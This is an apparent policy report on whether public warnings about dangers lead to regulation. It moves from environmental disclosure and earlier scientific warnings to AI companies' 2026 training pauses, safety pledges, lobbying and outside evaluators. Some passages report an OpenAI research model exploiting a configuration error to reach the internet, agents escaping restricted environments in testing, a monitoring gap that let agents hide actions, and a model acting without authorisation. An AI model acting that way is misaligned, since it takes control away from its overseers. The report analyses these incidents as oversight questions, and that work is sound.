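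Reported releases nevertheless fell by 44% after disclosure became mandatory, and by 2005 they were 58% below their 1988 level. Regulators and legal scholars concluded that publicity alone could clean up an industry. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review in a California law journal, describes how this apparent success inspired disclosure rules across environmental law, and argues that most of those rules have failed.

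Reported releases can fall much more than actual releases, because plants report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that uses 10,100 pounds and releases 1,000 can cut its use to 9,900 pounds, and its reported releases will drop to zero although it still releases almost as much. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated from Massachusetts data that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases there may have come from plants that no longer had to report. Rankings that sort plants into four groups by performance could be wrong up to 45% of the time, so campaigners who use them to shame the worst polluters may target the wrong plants.

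Companies also changed how they estimated their releases, or sent waste to other sites. Early checks found that actual releases could be up to 2.5 times the reported amount. The law review concludes that the inventory is not causing companies to pollute less.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Bennear's 40% is an upper limit, so at least 60% of the reported decline in Massachusetts has some other explanation, and part of it may be cleaner production. But it would also be wrong to credit disclosure with the rest, because Massachusetts passed a law in 1989 requiring large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, and Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990.

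Research on who reacted to the inventory is also mixed. A 1995 study by James Hamilton found that share prices fell briefly when companies first disclosed their releases. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* found no significant investor reaction for oil refineries after correcting a shortcoming in the earlier method. Homebuyers may have paid more attention. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that house prices in the affected areas fell by 2% to 3% when power plants and some other industries joined the inventory in 1998.

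Bui thinks refineries most likely cleaned up because state and local governments used the data. If so, the best-known example of disclosure as an alternative to regulation worked mainly by helping regulators. The law review similarly finds disclosure most promising when it supports ordinary regulation or lawsuits.

Managers may also have learned from the reporting, because before 1986 many companies had never added up what their plants released. In 1988 Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%, a year before the public saw any figures. A disclosure rule can change a company by making it measure a problem, although according to the law review, the success stories all date from soon after the inventory began.

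### Labels that few people read

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Californians see these warnings in car parks, hotels and shops, and often ignore them. A typical warning does not indicate whether the risk is large or trivial. The policy fails at the third step of the action cycle.

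Manufacturers took more notice. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites research by Claudia Polsky and Megan Schwarzman showing that the law prompted better information about toxic chemicals, which dramatically changed many companies' decisions. Companies can avoid the label by removing the chemical, and private citizens can sue those that fail to give a required warning. In 2012, for example, Coca-Cola and Pepsi had their suppliers change a caramel colouring so their drinks would not need a cancer warning in California. The state's list has also led directly to new state and federal rules on toxic substances.

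The label therefore had more effect on companies, which would have had to print it, than on customers. Its success is qualified, because the replacement for a listed chemical is not guaranteed to be any safer.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied this with jars of coins. One person guessed a jar's value after a brief look from a distance, helped by a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Only some of the guessers knew about this conflict of interest.

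Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those who had to disclose it suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they guessed higher than those who didn't know.

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel morally licensed to exaggerate once they have warned the listener. They may also expect the listener to discount their figure, and raise it to compensate. In further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that each mechanism can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

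Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In practice, a doctor who takes money from a drug company usually believes his own advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar idea with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

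The result applies most directly to statements about the speaker's own interests. An AI executive who tells listeners to be sceptical because he has shares in his company resembles an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest, and his candour does not guarantee that the rest of what he says is unbiased. The effect is less clear when a company discloses a danger in its product, because outsiders can sometimes check the claim and the people at risk may never have heard it.

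Moral licensing could still occur. A company that has published a frank report about a dangerous model might feel it has done its duty and release the model with fewer safeguards. This is a guess, since the coin-jar experiments did not test it. A warning can also give a company legal protection, as the tobacco industry later found.

### How alarm becomes law

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why some subjects suddenly receive serious attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that flow mostly independently.

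The first stream consists of problems, meaning conditions that people have come to think the government should address. Statistics, accidents and complaints all add to it. The second consists of policy proposals, which specialists spend years drafting and criticising, often long before anyone influential wants one. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

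A new law is likely only when the three streams come together. Kingdon called such an opportunity a "policy window", and the people who use it to promote a proposal they favour "policy entrepreneurs". A window may close within months, so a proposal that nobody has drafted by then will probably come too late. A public warning adds to the problem stream and may affect the politics, but legislators alarmed by it still need a workable proposal to vote on.

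Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, the sudden and visible harms that put a problem on the political agenda. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which also required new tankers to have double hulls.

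Birkland found that hurricanes changed preparedness policy less than earthquakes did. Seismologists and engineers formed an organised group with their own proposals, but there was no comparable group of advocates for hurricanes. After a hurricane, politicians mostly competed to send relief.

Disclosure laws also often follow crises. In *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil list crises as one of three factors that made targeted transparency an ordinary part of policy, because crises helped overcome the political forces that favoured secrecy. American food labelling followed reports of filthy meatpacking plants in 1906, rules on company accounts followed the stock market crash of 1929, and the Toxics Release Inventory followed the Bhopal gas leak of 1984.

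These stories are easy to overinterpret, because people remember the disasters that produced laws and forget the others. Kingdon's theory is also much easier to apply in hindsight, since the clearest sign that a policy window was open is that a measure was adopted.

### Does majority opinion move policy?

Polls show that large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI, but political scientists disagree about how much influence majorities have on policy.

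Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the most famous study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They also estimated what people with middle incomes and those with incomes near the top wanted, and which side the main interest groups took.

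Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion had almost no influence on policy once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, although proposals popular with middle-income people did pass more often. They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they were. Proposals that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time. Even a very large majority in favour of AI safety standards therefore wouldn't guarantee their adoption.

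Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion influences the outcome. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir argued separately that the statistical method could miss the influence of ordinary citizens even if it were substantial.

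Counting wins can also mislead, because it treats a proposal as a disagreement if 51% of one group and 49% of the other support it, even though neither group would much mind the result. The critics showed that Gilens and Page had not proved ordinary opinion powerless, but they did not show that a majority usually gets the changes it wants. The bias against change does not depend on whether the rich or the middle class has more influence.

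How much people care also matters. In a 2003 review of earlier research, Paul Burstein found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one when the issue was important to voters. Legislators risk little by ignoring the majority on a subject that few people vote on. AI may be such a subject, since very few voters in The Argument's poll ranked it among their top issues.

### Three earlier warnings

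After scientists warned about recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and tobacco, it took from two years to more than four decades for measures to follow.

Recombinant DNA technology lets biologists join genes from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg and including several who did this kind of work, published a letter warning that some of the new combinations might be dangerous. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

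As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. They bound everyone who did this research with NIH money. That included most American laboratories in the field, but not private companies.

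Berg and his colleagues, who gave the warning, asked for an immediate pause. They bore most of the burden themselves, because it delayed their own careers. They also had a single main funder, which could enforce the rules without a new law. The people who signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter were in a weaker position, and their letter did not ask for an immediate pause.

Some people think Asilomar proved that scientists can regulate themselves, while others think the scientists exaggerated the danger. The expected harm did not occur, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years. Critics complain that biologists ran the meeting largely for biologists and left out questions such as biological weapons. Congress considered many bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 but passed none, so the guidelines may have helped prevent stricter regulation.

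In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. They soon called for an end to CFC releases. That December DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress it would stop making CFCs if credible scientific data showed they could not be used without threatening health. The company repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements while disputing that such data existed.

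The first measures against CFCs came fairly quickly because spray cans were easy to replace. Americans began buying pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, one large manufacturer gave up CFCs in 1975, and the United States banned most sprays that contained them in 1978. The CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to replace. Around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes, and the industry organised to oppose new limits.

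In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont began supporting international limits the following year, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Historians dispute why DuPont changed its position. The reason may have been the science, the prospect of selling substitutes, or fear of American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. The Antarctic discovery surely helped, but the cause of the ozone loss was still uncertain, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty did not rest on the discovery.

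Early in 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to honour its promise to stop making CFCs if the evidence against them became strong enough. The chief executive refused, saying the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a large scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, more than 13 years after making the promise. Such a promise is weak when the company that made it also judges the evidence, but this one did give the senators a specific commitment to hold DuPont to.

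Of the three cases, tobacco was the slowest to lead to measures. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's senior public health doctor, published an expert committee's finding that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The committee said the hazard warranted "appropriate remedial action" but left others to decide what action to take.

Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets, which appeared in 1966. The same law prevented states and the Federal Trade Commission from demanding anything stronger for several years. Cigarette companies later defended themselves in court by citing the labels and arguing that smokers had known the risks. Cigarette advertising on television and radio ended in 1971, but the Food and Drug Administration had no clear power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

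Even so, publicity and the measures that gradually followed greatly reduced smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with fewer than 15% by the early 2020s. Higher taxes and indoor smoking bans caused part of the decline, as did information that made people want to quit or never start. These causes are hard to separate, partly because people who believed smoking was dangerous were also more willing to vote for the taxes and bans.

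| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Biologists, some of whom did the research | Two university chemists | A government expert committee |
| What they asked for | A pause on two kinds of experiment, then guidelines | An end to CFC releases | "Appropriate remedial action" |
| Who bore the cost | The researchers, through delay | Chemical companies and makers of sprays and refrigerators | Cigarette companies, tobacco farmers and smokers |
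| Substitute | Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria | Easy for sprays, slow for refrigeration | None that satisfied most smokers |
| Delay | 2 years to the guidelines | 4 years to the American ban on most sprays, 13 to the treaty | 2 years to a mild label, 45 to federal regulation of cigarettes |

### When publicity has led to measures

Together with the research on disclosure, these cases suggest five conditions under which publicity has led to measures.

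1. Someone asked for a definite step. Berg's letter told laboratories what to stop doing, while the 1964 report let Congress choose the weakest remedy available.
2. The people who had to change could afford to. CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business, but a cigarette company had little else to sell.
3. Some authority could enforce the step. The NIH could withhold money, and Californians can sue a company that leaves off a warning.
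4. Delay became costly for those who resisted. An oil spill, the threat of a stricter rule or an unwelcome label can all have this effect.
5. Independent people could check the danger. Companies found it harder to dispute an ozone loss that government and university scientists had measured for themselves.

The evidence for the fifth is the weakest, because the fastest of the three responses was to a danger that Berg and his colleagues warned about before anyone had observed it. Perhaps evidence of harm matters less when the people who must change give the warning themselves than when they oppose it.

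The second condition also depends partly on politics. DuPont searched harder for substitutes when it expected regulation than when it thought regulation was unlikely. A company that says no alternative exists may be right only because it has not yet had a reason to develop one.

Historians have studied these three cases because they were important, and all three dangers eventually led to some kind of measure. Warnings that led to no action are much harder to find, and some of them may have met all five conditions. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a cheap solution makes it easier to ask for something definite and gives companies less reason to resist. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and three cases cover at most three of them.

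## What have AI companies done about the dangers they describe?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models and paused training in 2026, though this put them at some disadvantage. But the pauses that have ended lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and several companies lobbied against a law that would have required safety plans.

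### Models held back and training paused

The table shows where each pause or withheld release stood in early December 2026.

| Act | What it cost the company | What outsiders could check | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations (April) | Sales to everyone else, offset by publicity | The model's abilities | Partly, since Anthropic has released later Mythos models |
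| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | About two weeks of that training | Very little | Yes, by 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | Probably 11 days or less | Some of the flaws it found | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | An October launch | That the model is not on sale, but not why | Not by 18 November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Little so far | No, January at the earliest |
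| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models (November) | Sales of any new model | Whether it releases one | No |

It is unclear how much Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos. The company gave up sales to the general public and promised the selected organisations up to $100 million worth of free use, but it also got worldwide publicity. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that the model was unusually good at hacking, but they are not evidence that withholding it was a sacrifice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card came out on 9 November, as Anthropic's newest released model.

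OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face incident and affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI says that for two weeks it stopped the part of this work that prepares models for release, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but other reports date it to 20 September, in which case the pause lasted at most 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet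 access during frontier training. One of those flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that at least some of the work took place.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a company's fixes were enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

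OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled tasks without authorisation. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The decision may also have been ordinary commercial caution, because few customers want an agent that does things they haven't authorised.

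Anthropic's November delay is the longest of the training pauses. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model because it wanted better security and alignment first. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

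The delay was easier for Anthropic because it still had Mythos 5.2 to sell and had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. Smaller research projects also continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic has also begun to wait before using a new model to help build its successors. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new generation took six months to build, a 14-day wait would add about 8% to that time, and a 90-day wait would add about half. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

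### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of ability at which a model would become more dangerous and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

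Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

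The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

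Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the purpose of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Instead, it now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

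The third reason is sound, but Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. This means it had promised to pause in a situation it expected to reach, and withdrew the promise as that situation came closer. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

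OpenAI's promises have similar gaps. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. Since 2025 the framework has also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of such policies, but nobody can enforce those conditions.

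According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed its next model because its safeguards were not yet good enough. The old policy would have required roughly the same thing, but Anthropic now chooses the standard and the length of the pause as it goes along.

### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' lobbying shows how willing they were to have safety measures required by law. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful AI models. But in August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 as it neared a final vote. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, follow them, and be able to shut a model down. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. The bill's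 sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were.

Google and Meta opposed the bill too, while Musk supported it even though he owned an AI company. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators weakened it, mainly by limiting the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he stopped short of endorsing it. Anthropic had warned about catastrophe more insistently than any other company, yet it asked for a law that would apply mostly after a catastrophe had happened. It argued that nobody yet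 knew which precautions worked, and that companies would find better ones if the law held them responsible for results.

A year later Anthropic endorsed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which became law. It requires large developers to publish safety policies, as Anthropic already did, so the company gave up little by supporting it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed certain federal or European agreements.

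The companies and their executives have also put money into elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes state regulation of AI. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge, Anthropic gave $20 million (about 0.025% of what it later raised in its share sale) to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

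Lobbying is useful evidence because outsiders can read the companies' letters and look up many of their donations. The lobbying record supports criticism of OpenAI more than criticism of Anthropic. OpenAI called for regulation in general but opposed the strongest bill that came close to becoming law. Anthropic's support for regulation has grown over time, and the waiting period that Amodei now wants would restrict his own company's research.

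His critics still see regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, said that rules aimed at frontier companies would shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reported. A start-up would not have to follow such rules until it reached the frontier, but by then they might be hard to change.

### How well have companies kept their promises?

Three projects have scored companies on their promises or their openness. The most direct is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including to test models for dangers before release and to protect them from theft. The researchers divided the promises into specific points and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

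OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score on that promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of security measures, though the company may still have them. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, but a promise that nobody can check gives the public little assurance. Amodei wrote in his November essay, for example, that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but readers cannot tell how serious they were or how many remain.

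Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only openness. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each built its main model, what the model could do and how people used it. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed many of the questions and some of the companies, so only part of the fall can reflect growing secrecy. The companies that warn most about their products are therefore not especially open about them, although the index gives no extra points for publishing the facts that matter most for catastrophic risk.

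For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

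The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and it chose the indicators and the graders, so the low marks are not surprising. The ranking is more informative than the grades. Like the White House study, it places OpenAI near the top, though different people did the two assessments, using different methods. All three projects came before the pauses of 2026.

### Would a company that believed its warnings stop?

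Even a sincere company may keep building AI if it thinks stopping alone would be useless. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could even do harm, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

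This reply depends on two claims. The events of autumn 2026 support the first, that rivals would carry on. While OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding ability.

The evidence for the second claim, that the rivals are less careful, is mixed. If the leading company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its closest rival has a 20% chance, the danger doubles when the leader quits and the rival takes its place. But if the rival is just as careful, quitting doesn't increase the danger and gains a few months. Only a third of a grade separates Anthropic and OpenAI from Google DeepMind on the AI Safety Index. Handing the lead to one of the companies with a D would be worse, but Google is ahead of them too. Each company also has an obvious reason to think itself the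 most responsible.

Even if both claims are true, they justify keeping up with rivals, not speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's chief executive was urging everyone to slow down while the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

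A company that doubles its pace but loses six weeks in a year still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as before, so Anthropic's delay offsets only part of its acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the companies could still choose to stop.

The recent pauses also weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. A company can evidently pause for six weeks on its own, but perhaps not for a year.

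One company's example has sometimes influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's outside evaluators. But both measures left the rivals free to keep building. Nobody has yet seen whether a long pause by one leading company would persuade the others to join it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

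In September, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but they could easily interpret those promises narrowly. Both companies had at first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters.

Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

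Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses them. The team's small size is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

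OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is a set of separate projects with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second project on monitoring.
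- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

This is less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its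 relationships with the assessors.

OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not met the promise, but praised its choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced it to let them in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under September's White House accord.

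The rules on publication matter as much as access. If an employee told Apollo Research that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

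METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can add. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and saying the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was literally correct but would have given readers the wrong impression.

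The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have prompted the announcement.

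Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though not the main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He also said the project had begun well before the September promise and was separate from it.

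The more errors evaluators can find and publish, the more reliable a company's statements become. Suppose 20 out of 100 new models have crossed a danger threshold, but the company admits it for only ten of them. It then calls the other 90 safe and is wrong about 11% of them. If evaluators expose five of the ten errors, the company is wrong about roughly 6% of the 85 models it still calls safe. If narrow access lets evaluators expose only one error, the error rate is still about 10%. Giving evaluators access can also make a company's warnings more credible. Amodei said in September that AI was greatly speeding up its own development, and two months later people outside his company had seen the internal data and broadly agreed.

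## What have governments done after AI companies' warnings?

After AI companies issued warnings in 2023 and 2026, the US government mostly made voluntary agreements with them. In June 2026 it forced a developer to withdraw two models, but lifted that order 18 days later. The European Union and several American states have passed binding rules, though they began most of that work before the 2026 warnings.

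### After the 2023 warnings

The White House was already talking to AI companies when their chief executives signed the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris had met Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft earlier that month, and ChatGPT had been in the news since the previous November. On 21 July, seven companies made the first White House commitments, which included letting outside experts test models before release. The commitments were not legally binding, and researchers later found public evidence that the companies had kept only about half of them.

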